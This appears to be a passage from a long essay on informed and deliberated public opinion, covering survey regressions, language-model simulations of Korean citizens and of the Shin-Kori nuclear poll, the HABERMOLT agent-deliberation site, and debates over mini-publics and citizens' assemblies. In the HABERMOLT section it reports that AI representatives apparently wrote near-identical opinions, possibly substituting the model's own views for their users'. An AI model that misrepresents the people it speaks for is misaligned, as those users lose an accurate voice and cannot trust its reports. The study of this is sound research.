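The older method needs only an ordinary survey. The political scientist Larry Bartels applied it to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens later used versions of it for opinions on policy. It works like this:

1. Measure how much each respondent knows about politics, for instance with a short factual quiz.
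2. Fit an equation that relates opinion to knowledge, to characteristics such as age and income, and to combinations of the two. The combinations allow for the possibility that knowledge goes with different opinions in different groups.
3. Give every respondent the highest knowledge score, leave their other characteristics alone, and use the equation to predict their opinion.
4. Average the predictions and compare the result with what people actually said.

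Here is an invented example. A city surveys residents about a congestion charge and scores their knowledge, K, from 0 (no quiz questions right) to 1 (all of them right). Drivers average 0.4 and non-drivers 0.5. Suppose that the equations are

share of drivers in favour = 0.30 + 0.25K
share of non-drivers in favour = 0.80 − 0.20K.

| | Share of residents | Support now | Predicted support at K = 1 |
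|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Non-drivers | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Everyone | 100% | 52% | 57% |

Support rises by 15 points among drivers but falls by 10 among non-drivers, so overall support rises by only 5 points. The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 5, but different equations could just as easily have widened it.

The equation predicts a driver's informed preference from the answers of other drivers who know more, without anyone informing her and observing whether she reconsiders. "Fully informed" means only a perfect quiz score. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) cites a much more demanding idea from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defined people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including the hindsight they would have after living with each choice. No survey respondent has that hindsight,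 so the equation can't predict what someone with it would want.

### Estimates from American surveys

Bartels used surveys from the six presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to test two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance does little harm. Voters might use shortcuts, such as party labels, to vote as they would with full information. If they didn't, their mistakes might still cancel out across millions of people.

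He rejected both. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the prediction for a fully informed voter with similar characteristics. Much of this difference cancelled out in the national result, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels describes actual choices in *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses.

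Althaus applied the method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. He found that differences in knowledge between social groups can make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would if everyone were well informed.

### Unmeasured differences

People who know a lot about politics may also differ from others in ways that the survey didn't measure. Suppose some of the drivers in the invented city are keen cyclists, and the survey didn't ask about cycling. The charge has the support of 70% of the cyclists and 30% of the other drivers, however much they know about it. Because cyclists take more interest in transport, they make up none of the drivers who score 0, a quarter of those who score 0.4 and 62.5% of those with full marks. Support among drivers with full marks is then

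0.625 × 70% + 0.375 × 30% = 55%.

If the share of cyclists rises steadily with the score, the survey produces the same equation for drivers as before, even though teaching drivers all the facts would not change any of their minds.

This seems to be a serious problem in practice. Most evidence that informed voters behave differently comes from surveys that question people only once. Techniques that deal better with unmeasured differences often cut the estimated effect of information to between a quarter and a half of its former size. If Bartels's ten points shrank as much, they would become between two and a half and five.

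Opinions can also affect which facts people learn. Before the Danish euro referendum, each side mostly learned facts that supported its position, so a quiz with more questions about the euro's benefits would have made supporters of the euro look better informed.

### Comparing predictions with real changes

Giving information to a random selection of people avoids these problems. A post on the LSE USAPP blog (2014) describes such an experiment with American voters. As the regression method assumes, the information had the most effect on people who had started with the least, and none on those who were already fully informed.

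However, the post concludes that a better-informed electorate would benefit the Democrats, whereas Bartels estimated that the party would have done slightly worse. Both could be right, since the elections were different. How "fully informed" voters behave may also depend on which facts they learned. In the experiment, the people who responded most were those least able to match their policy preferences to the right party, and a general quiz may not measure that ability.

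The regressions have the same aim as a deliberative poll, which Luskin and colleagues describe as a glimpse of a hypothetical public that is more engaged and better informed. In *Knowledge and collective preferences*, Sturgis (2003) used both methods on the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates. With either method, knowledge strongly affected individuals' preferences. These changes largely cancelled out on most issues, but overall opinion still shifted substantially on a significant minority.

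This is the best support for the regression method, but two methods that both predict little overall change on most issues will look similar even if they disagree about individuals. The few issues with large shifts are a better test. Deliberation also does more than teach facts. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, participants who learned more did not generally change their opinions more, and an equation based on quiz scores could not have predicted that opponents of immigration would move much further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones.

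### Simulated citizens

A newer method uses a language model to simulate citizens. Researchers give each copy of the model, or *agent*, a description of a person and have it answer survey questions or debate with other agents. In principle, this could predict the effects of discussion as well as those of knowledge.

Such a simulation needs agents that start with the same spread of opinions as the population and change their opinions because of what other agents say. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They compared the answers of 640 invented Korean citizens, balanced by sex, age, education and region, with national survey results on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. They used six models, mainly GPT-6-sol.

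Across the eight questions, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents choosing a given option differed from the real share by an average of 31 percentage points. For example, almost all the agents preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61% of the people surveyed. The agents also failed to reproduce differences between social groups. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured an option more than another did, the agents matched the direction of the difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other 10.

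The agents were also too much alike. When Jang and colleagues gave them some of the original survey questions, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region made the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

The average error was 41 points with no description of the person and 30 with four demographic facts. A full life story did no better, at 31. The other five models were wrong by 23 to 31 points.

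### Debates and monologues

Jang and colleagues tested whether agents influence one another by putting them in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of debate. They then reran the same rooms as *sealed monologues*, in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements.

Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, compared with 39% to 44% in the monologues. In five models, the average final split differed between debates and monologues by less than half an agent out of six. Other agents had a small effect on individual rooms, mainly on the question of whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts. This was the only question on which GPT-6-sol's agents were initially divided fairly evenly.

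The transcripts showed little evidence of this. Two other language models scored the debates and the monologues on the quality of their reasons, concern for the common good and respect, and the monologues did at least as well as the debates on all three.

On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms also ended in about the same place whether the agents had all started on one side, all on the other, or three on each. This is probably because the model has a default answer rather than because deliberation is free of path dependence, since the rooms ended on the side that most agents had chosen in the survey, and real opinion lay outside the range of end points on five of the seven questions. The same result among real people would be good evidence against path dependence.

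A researcher can also change how open-minded a simulated public looks by adding or deleting one sentence in the instructions. When the first prompt included a line reminding each agent which side it supported, the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. The share fell in every other model too, though in one it fell only to 27%.

### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation. Jang and colleagues used the first survey to build 498 agents for each model, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They chose the respondents to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex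 and age. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six.

The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | **57.0** | **59.3** | **59.2** | – |
| Agents: GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
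| Agents: GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Agents: GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| Agents: DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Agents: Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Agents: Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel recommended resuming construction, but in all six simulations most agents finished in favour of halting it. After the debates, the models were wrong by 10 to 29 points. Repeating the panel's first result as the prediction would have been wrong by 2.2 points. In four of the six models, the monologues ended closer to the real result than the debates did.

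Some of the simulated figures look accurate only if we ignore how the agents reached them. After the information stage, Qwen's share was 61.4%, close to the panel's 59.3%, but it had fallen by almost 28 points while the panel's had risen by about two. When Jang and colleagues told each agent which side its real counterpart had first chosen, GPT-4.1-mini finished at 53.8%, not significantly different from the panel's result. But its share had first dropped from 44.0% to 37.8%, and it recovered mostly because agents took the side they were told was theirs, so the simulation had been given part of the answer it was supposed to predict.

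The steady real figures are also slightly misleading, because they leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at the start to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues offered the agents an undecided option, 11% to 67% chose it at the start, depending on the model, and 0% to 27% chose it after the debate.

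When two real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models correctly identified the group more favourable to resuming in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of support within each group were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

In another test, each agent read an argument against its current position, and only the label on the argument varied. With no label, 74.5% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides. This rose to 92.6% when the label said that the agent had made the argument itself, and fell to 33.5% when it named an expert and 18.1% when it named another participant. In all six models, agents were less likely to accept an argument labeled as another participant's than the same argument with no label. If a real panel reacted like this to labels, we would call it highly manipulable.

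All six models had information about the panel's recommendation to resume construction, but this doesn't explain their errors. When Jang and colleagues gave the reactors a fictional name, no model came more than two points closer to the real result, and GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7%.

The simulation was a simplified version of the event. The agents had two short summaries, with no moderators and no experts to question, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Better materials might have changed how the agents' opinions moved, but the limited materials can't explain why five of the six models differed significantly from the panel before anyone had read anything. Richer records might reduce that initial gap, although life stories made no difference in the earlier survey.

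Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to read. Over a debate, the average number of distinct reasons per agent rose from 2.3 to 4.1. Nobody has checked whether real citizens would give these reasons. *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) fixes each simulated voter's opinion in advance instead of predicting it, and tests only which arguments the voters see.

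### AI representatives

An agent might do better if it could ask the person it speaks for. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views.
2. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough about her. It then writes an opinion in her name. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her on the topic.
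3. Agents read one another's opinions and can propose a statement for the whole group.
4. Every agent ranks the statements. The site combines the rankings with a voting rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Late statements enter in the middle of each existing ranking.
5. The user can correct her agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows her something the agent has done.

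By the time of the study, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using a score that equals 1 when texts have the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

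This resembles the uniformity of the simulated Koreans, and Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views were replacing the users'. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

Low and colleagues also compared the site's method of choosing a group statement with nine alternatives in ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements best fitted each user's notes and opinion, and the site's method did best. But its statements were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements fitted the notes and opinions less well. Because the judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, a statement could fit those perfectly and still misrepresent the users themselves.

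Users are supposed to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A revision also doesn't show whether the agent had misrepresented the user or she had changed her mind.

The site therefore at best estimates what its users already think, because they are absent when the agents exchange arguments. Some users might reconsider after reading the winning statement, but Low and colleagues leave open whether any do.

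## Whether deliberated preferences can stand in for the public's

A user can at least correct an AI agent that speaks for her. People outside a mini-public have no such control over it, although organisers often present its conclusions as the public's. They rely on an argument with three steps:

1. A representative sample of the public deliberated and concluded X.
2. So the whole public would conclude X if it deliberated.
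3. So X should carry weight in public decisions.

### Who comes and who sets the terms

A random sample stops being random when people turn down the invitation. In Manchester, 301 of the 869 people interviewed came to the event. Suppose 60% of those who came favoured a proposal after deliberating. If everyone who stayed away would have rejected it after deliberating, support among all 869 would have been 21%, and if they would all have accepted it, 86%. Neither extreme is plausible, but organisers can narrow the range only by assuming that the absentees would have responded to deliberation much as similar participants did. They can match a sample to the census on age, sex and education, but not on interest in deliberating, which the census doesn't record.

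Whoever sets the agenda limits what a deliberating group can conclude. Residents who have to choose between three routes for a bypass can't conclude that the town should spend the money on buses. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, suggests regularly polling citizens on which issues matter most and convening mini-publics on the top ones. This would take the choice of subject away from officials, but someone would still have to write the list of options. An advisory board can check a briefing for balance, though it will probably do this best for views that already have organised defenders.

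Critics on both sides suspect organisers of abusing this control. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) cites the judge Richard Posner, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". It also cites the economist Dean Baker, who criticised the discussion materials for a series of forums on the US budget, noted a prominent conservative funder, and dismissed the forums as propaganda.

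If deliberative polling regularly favoured one side, opinions should move the same way in poll after poll. Gastil and colleagues looked for this pattern in 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in countries including the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Average opinion had changed significantly on each statement. Coders who didn't know the hypotheses rated how strongly each statement expressed each of five values. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the change in support in percentage points, so a rise from 36% to 51% counted as +15.

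| Value | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism, as opposed to conservatism | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders) | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 |
| Collectivism | 0.11 |

There was no sign of a general move to the left or right. But with only 65 statements, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.23 to 0.26, so the study could have missed a modest shift in either direction. The evidence of a move towards cosmopolitan statements (p = 0.04) and egalitarian ones (p = 0.09) is weak, especially because the tests counted only movement in the predicted direction. The collectivism result seems to contain an error. Gastil and colleagues give a p-value of 0.09, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements would give about 0.19.

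The pattern was stronger on the 25 statements about matters of fact, such as "more free trade means more jobs", where the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Participants may have learned something. Gastil and colleagues also suggest that talk of the common good could *prime* people, making collectivist ideas come to mind more easily without giving any reason to accept them. That would be a form of manipulability, even if nobody intended it.

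Opinions could shift in a consistent direction across polls without bias, because the public might often be mistaken in the same way. Even if there is no consistent direction, individual polls could still be unfair, with slants that cancel out. The test is therefore useful against the charge that deliberation is covertly a left-wing project, but an organiser defending a particular poll still has to show that its booklet was fair.

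### Whose way of talking counts

Posner's complaint about the articulate resembles an older argument from the left. The political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997), who is not the Sanders who analysed Europolis, argued that deliberation favours people who are already advantaged. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deliberation asks people to give calm, general reasons that others can accept.
2. Advantaged people have more practice at talking like this, and listeners more readily treat what they say as reasonable.
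3. So the advantaged have more influence even when the rules are equal and their arguments are no better.

She drew on studies of American juries, in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than well-off white men, were interrupted more often and almost never became foreman. On this view, a sample can include the right number of poor people and still reach the conclusions of its richer members.

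Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, accepts that advocates of deliberation have to show that less educated participants can influence the discussion, and treats this as an empirical question. The best evidence comes from *Deliberative Distortions*, which found that small groups in deliberative polls did not regularly move towards their advantaged members' initial views. Moderators and the absence of a verdict may explain why advantaged members had less sway in these groups than in juries.

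However, inequality could affect a discussion without producing that pattern. Pottle, in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, argues that the concepts people bring to a debate mostly reflect the perspectives of advantaged groups, which makes it harder for others to be understood even under ideal rules. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, a woman with unlimited speaking time could still have struggled to explain what was wrong with her boss's behaviour. If disadvantaged members already see an issue in advantaged members' terms, the two groups' opinions may match from the start, and a measure of who moves towards whom will detect nothing. Adaptive preferences would be equally hard to detect.

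Lupia and Norton, in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, add that participants can hardly help drawing conclusions from one another's bodies and ways of speaking. Lupia and Norton still think organisers can reduce the effect by changing the setting. Text-only discussion, for example, would hide people's appearance but favour those who write well.

A defender can also compare mini-publics with the alternatives. Lafont opposes giving mini-publics the power to decide, but she thinks they include marginalised voices better than courts, legislatures or the media do. People form their ordinary opinions under the same inequalities, without a moderator. Lynn Sanders's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a mini-public's conclusion comes from the arguments alone, but it doesn't make an ordinary poll a better guide to what the public would think.

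### Assemblies and referendums

The second step is about what millions of people would think if they deliberated, which nobody has observed. The closest thing to a check is to compare public votes with those of *citizens' assemblies*, mini-publics that usually meet over several months and vote on recommendations. In Canada and Ireland, the public later voted on some of the same subjects as the assemblies.

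| Referendum | What the assembly recommended | Support in the assembly | "Yes" vote in the referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | Single transferable vote: voters rank candidates in districts with several seats | 146 to 7 (95%) | 57.7% |
| Ontario, 2007 | Mixed-member proportional: extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote | 94 to 8 (92%) | 36.9% |
| Ireland, 2018 | Legal abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% | 66.4% |
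| Ireland, 2024 (family) | Constitutional protection for families not based on marriage | Majority | 32.3% |
| Ireland, 2024 (care) | Replace the clause on women's duties in the home with a state duty to support care | Majority | 26.1% |

British Columbia's proposal won a majority but failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. Only the Irish vote of 2018 looks like a close match between the public and the assembly, and that depends partly on which of the assembly's ballots we use. Voters decided whether to remove a constitutional restriction on abortion and let parliament legislate. In the assembly, 87% opposed keeping the restriction as it stood, and 57% wanted to replace it with a clause that explicitly left the matter to parliament. The public was about 21 points less favourable than the assembly on the first ballot, but 9 points more favourable than on the second.

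Even an exact match would not show that the assembly had correctly predicted an informed public's choice. Many Irish voters had surely held their views on abortion for years, and might have voted the same way without the assembly. The assembly may also have influenced voters and the politicians who called the referendum, so the two results may not be independent.

A mismatch between an assembly's recommendation and a referendum result is also inconclusive. Ontario's assembly spent months studying electoral systems, which most voters had not done. Advocates of deliberation expect informed and uninformed opinion to differ, so they can claim that 70% of voters would have supported the proposal after deliberating, even though 37% supported it in the referendum. A critic could claim that only 20% would have, and the referendum result is consistent with both claims.

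British Columbia held a second referendum on the same system in 2009, and support fell by almost 19 points, to 39%. The ballot had changed from a yes-or-no question to a choice between the old system and the new one, and four more years of politics had passed. At least one of the two results was a poor measure of informed opinion, unless that opinion had shifted by as much.

In 2024 the Irish government also changed the assembly's proposal before putting it to voters. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Someone who agreed with the assembly could have voted no because they found the government's wording too weak.

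A better test of the second step would put the same question to several random samples, with rival organisers choosing the briefing, experts and moderators for each. Similar conclusions across the samples would be good evidence that the conclusions did not depend on one organiser's choices. The test would still leave out people who never accept invitations to take part.

### Whether citizens should defer

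Suppose that the public really would conclude X after deliberating. Lafont argues that letting a mini-public decide on its behalf would still make politics less democratic. She presents this as a dilemma between two justifications:

1. Deliberation works as a *filter*, which improves participants' opinions, and random selection works as a *mirror*, which makes participants resemble the public at the start.
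2. If the mini-public should decide because its judgement is better, some other group might judge better still, such as experts or a jury screened for bias. It would also be unclear why ordinary citizens should vote on anything.
3. If it should decide because its members are like the rest of us, the filter is a problem, because it makes their opinions differ from ours.
4. The members also still disagree after deliberating, so a citizen who wasn't there can't assume that she would have joined the majority.
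5. Neither justification therefore lets citizens see the decision as their own.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) identifies the problem as *politically blind deference*, which means following someone without any reason to expect that their decisions match what you would decide if you had the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense, but a voter who knows nothing about trade policy and follows a group that shares her values does not.

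Lafont goes too far in claiming that a citizen has no more reason to think that the majority of a mini-public shares her values than that the minority does. If 70% of a representative sample concluded X, and the citizen knows nothing else relevant, there is a 70% chance that she would have concluded X too. Lafont herself accepts that deferring to majority rule isn't blind if you do it because it gets you your way most often.

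Citizens do know something about themselves, however, and this helps Lafont. Suppose 60% of a county lives in towns and 40% in villages, and that after deliberation 80% of the townspeople but only 30% of the villagers favour a bypass. The overall share in favour is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%.

A villager who followed the majority would have only a 30% chance of getting the answer she would have reached herself. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing how different groups voted and why, though a small sample would make the figures for each group imprecise.

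Deferring to a mini-public can also mislead other citizens about how much support a proposal has. Lafont imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but gets 80% because people with no opinion copied the mini-public. Its opponents would then face what looked like overwhelming public support.

Fishkin replies that citizens need not follow a mini-public blindly, because they can look at why its members changed their minds. He cites a Japanese deliberative poll on pensions, in which participants' support for replacing the existing system with individually invested funds fell from 69%, about the same share as in ordinary polls, to 29%. Fishkin says the participants had realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Lafont would answer that a citizen who has checked the reasons and agrees with them is trusting her own judgement rather than the mini-public's.

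Fishkin also argues that a government has to decide something, and that if it listens to the public at all, it should listen to the informed majority. Nobody would convict a defendant on a poll of the jury taken before the trial. This is a good argument for a minister to consult the poll taken after deliberation rather than the one taken before, but it doesn't give the participants in either poll the authority to decide, which jurors have by law.

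He adds that we all live under constitutions that other people wrote, often long ago, and that few of us took part in the lawsuits that shaped our rights. That is true, but citizens can campaign to amend a constitution and can vote out legislators who fail to amend it. They can't vote out the members of a mini-public, which disbands after its last session.

His preferred solution is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to take part in local meetings modelled on the deliberative poll. Automated moderators could make an online version cheaper. If nearly everyone deliberated, a sample would no longer need to stand in for the public. No country has tried this. A slanted briefing would also reach nearly everyone instead of only a sample.

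Lafont's deeper worry is about the public that a mini-public bypasses. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a shocking crime. Lafont objects that the public would remain as easy to inflame as before. She thinks politicians could not bring back the death penalty in Europe because an overwhelming majority has settled against it. In her view, only informing the wider public can produce that kind of protection.

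### Advice that the public can reject

Lafont does not want to abolish mini-publics. She proposes several uses that leave the decision with others:

- When a mini-public disagrees with majority opinion, a minority can use its conclusion to challenge the majority. Campaigners could cite it in a brief to the US Supreme Court, for example.
- When a mini-public agrees with the majority but the law does not, officials can no longer claim that people want the policy only because they don't understand it. Lafont mentions background checks on gun sales, which 85% of Americans supported at the time.
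- When most people have no opinion, as on gene editing or a trade agreement, a mini-public can identify the choices that deserve a public debate.

She also accepts that a mini-public might share power with an institution that voters don't directly control anyway, such as a court.

This position is stronger than her argument against deference because it holds even if the second step is doubtful. A campaigner who cites a mini-public gives people a reason to look at the issue again, and they can then judge the mini-public's reasons for themselves.

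However, officials can ignore advice. Leighninger (2026) writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that technically excellent processes often produce recommendations that are not acted on. Governments have tended to follow up more when they promised beforehand to put the recommendations to a vote or respond by a set date. Leighninger adds that officials answer to the whole electorate, so they usually need a critical mass of residents to be involved in some way. He recommends making deliberation a regular part of policymaking, as in Oregon, where citizen panels review measures before the public votes on them. Even voters who only knew about the panels' work showed changes in how much they felt they could influence politics.

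### Conclusions that go out of date

A deliberated preference also depends on what participants knew at the time. Participants in a 2019 deliberative poll might have reached different views with today's facts, even if none of them have since returned to their old opinions.

This was why Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of DeliberationBench. Of the 47 proposals that America in One Room covered in 2019, they kept only nine, on taxes and benefits. They included some less important questions about chatbots because the answers were newer, and they expect that many of the proposals they included will soon need new polls too.

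Policymaking often takes longer than that. Leighninger points out that citizens can organise and complete a deliberation within months, while a big policy decision can take years. Organisers could make it easier to tell when a conclusion is out of date by publishing the facts on which it most depends. If participants supported a bypass on the assumption that it would cost £40 million, a council should consult a new sample before spending £70 million. This would be harder for a conclusion about immigration, because people disagree about which facts matter.

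### Four uses of a deliberated preference

How much of the argument has to succeed depends on what we want to use the conclusion for.

Deliberation has to meet the fewest conditions when it is used as *evidence about arguments*. If most opponents of a proposal drop their objection once they hear the reply, the reply is worth sharing with other people. The participants don't have to be representative, though we would still want to know that the reply, rather than the moderator, changed their minds.

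*Advice* requires a reasonably varied sample and a fair briefing. A council can allow for known faults, for instance by giving less weight to a panel with few young members. It can also ask for the minority's reasons, which may be more useful than another percentage.

A benchmark such as the one Hewitt and colleagues built for chatbots must be current, and its users must accept the procedure behind it. If another organiser's poll would have moved opinion the other way, a chatbot could fail the benchmark just for disagreeing with one organiser's booklet.

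Deliberation alone cannot provide *authorisation*. Residents of Zeguo ranked infrastructure projects, but the local congress had the power to fund them. In Marousi, the party chose to let a mini-public select its candidate, and voters could still reject him. In both cases an existing institution gave the decision its authority, and citizens could still hold that institution responsible for the result.
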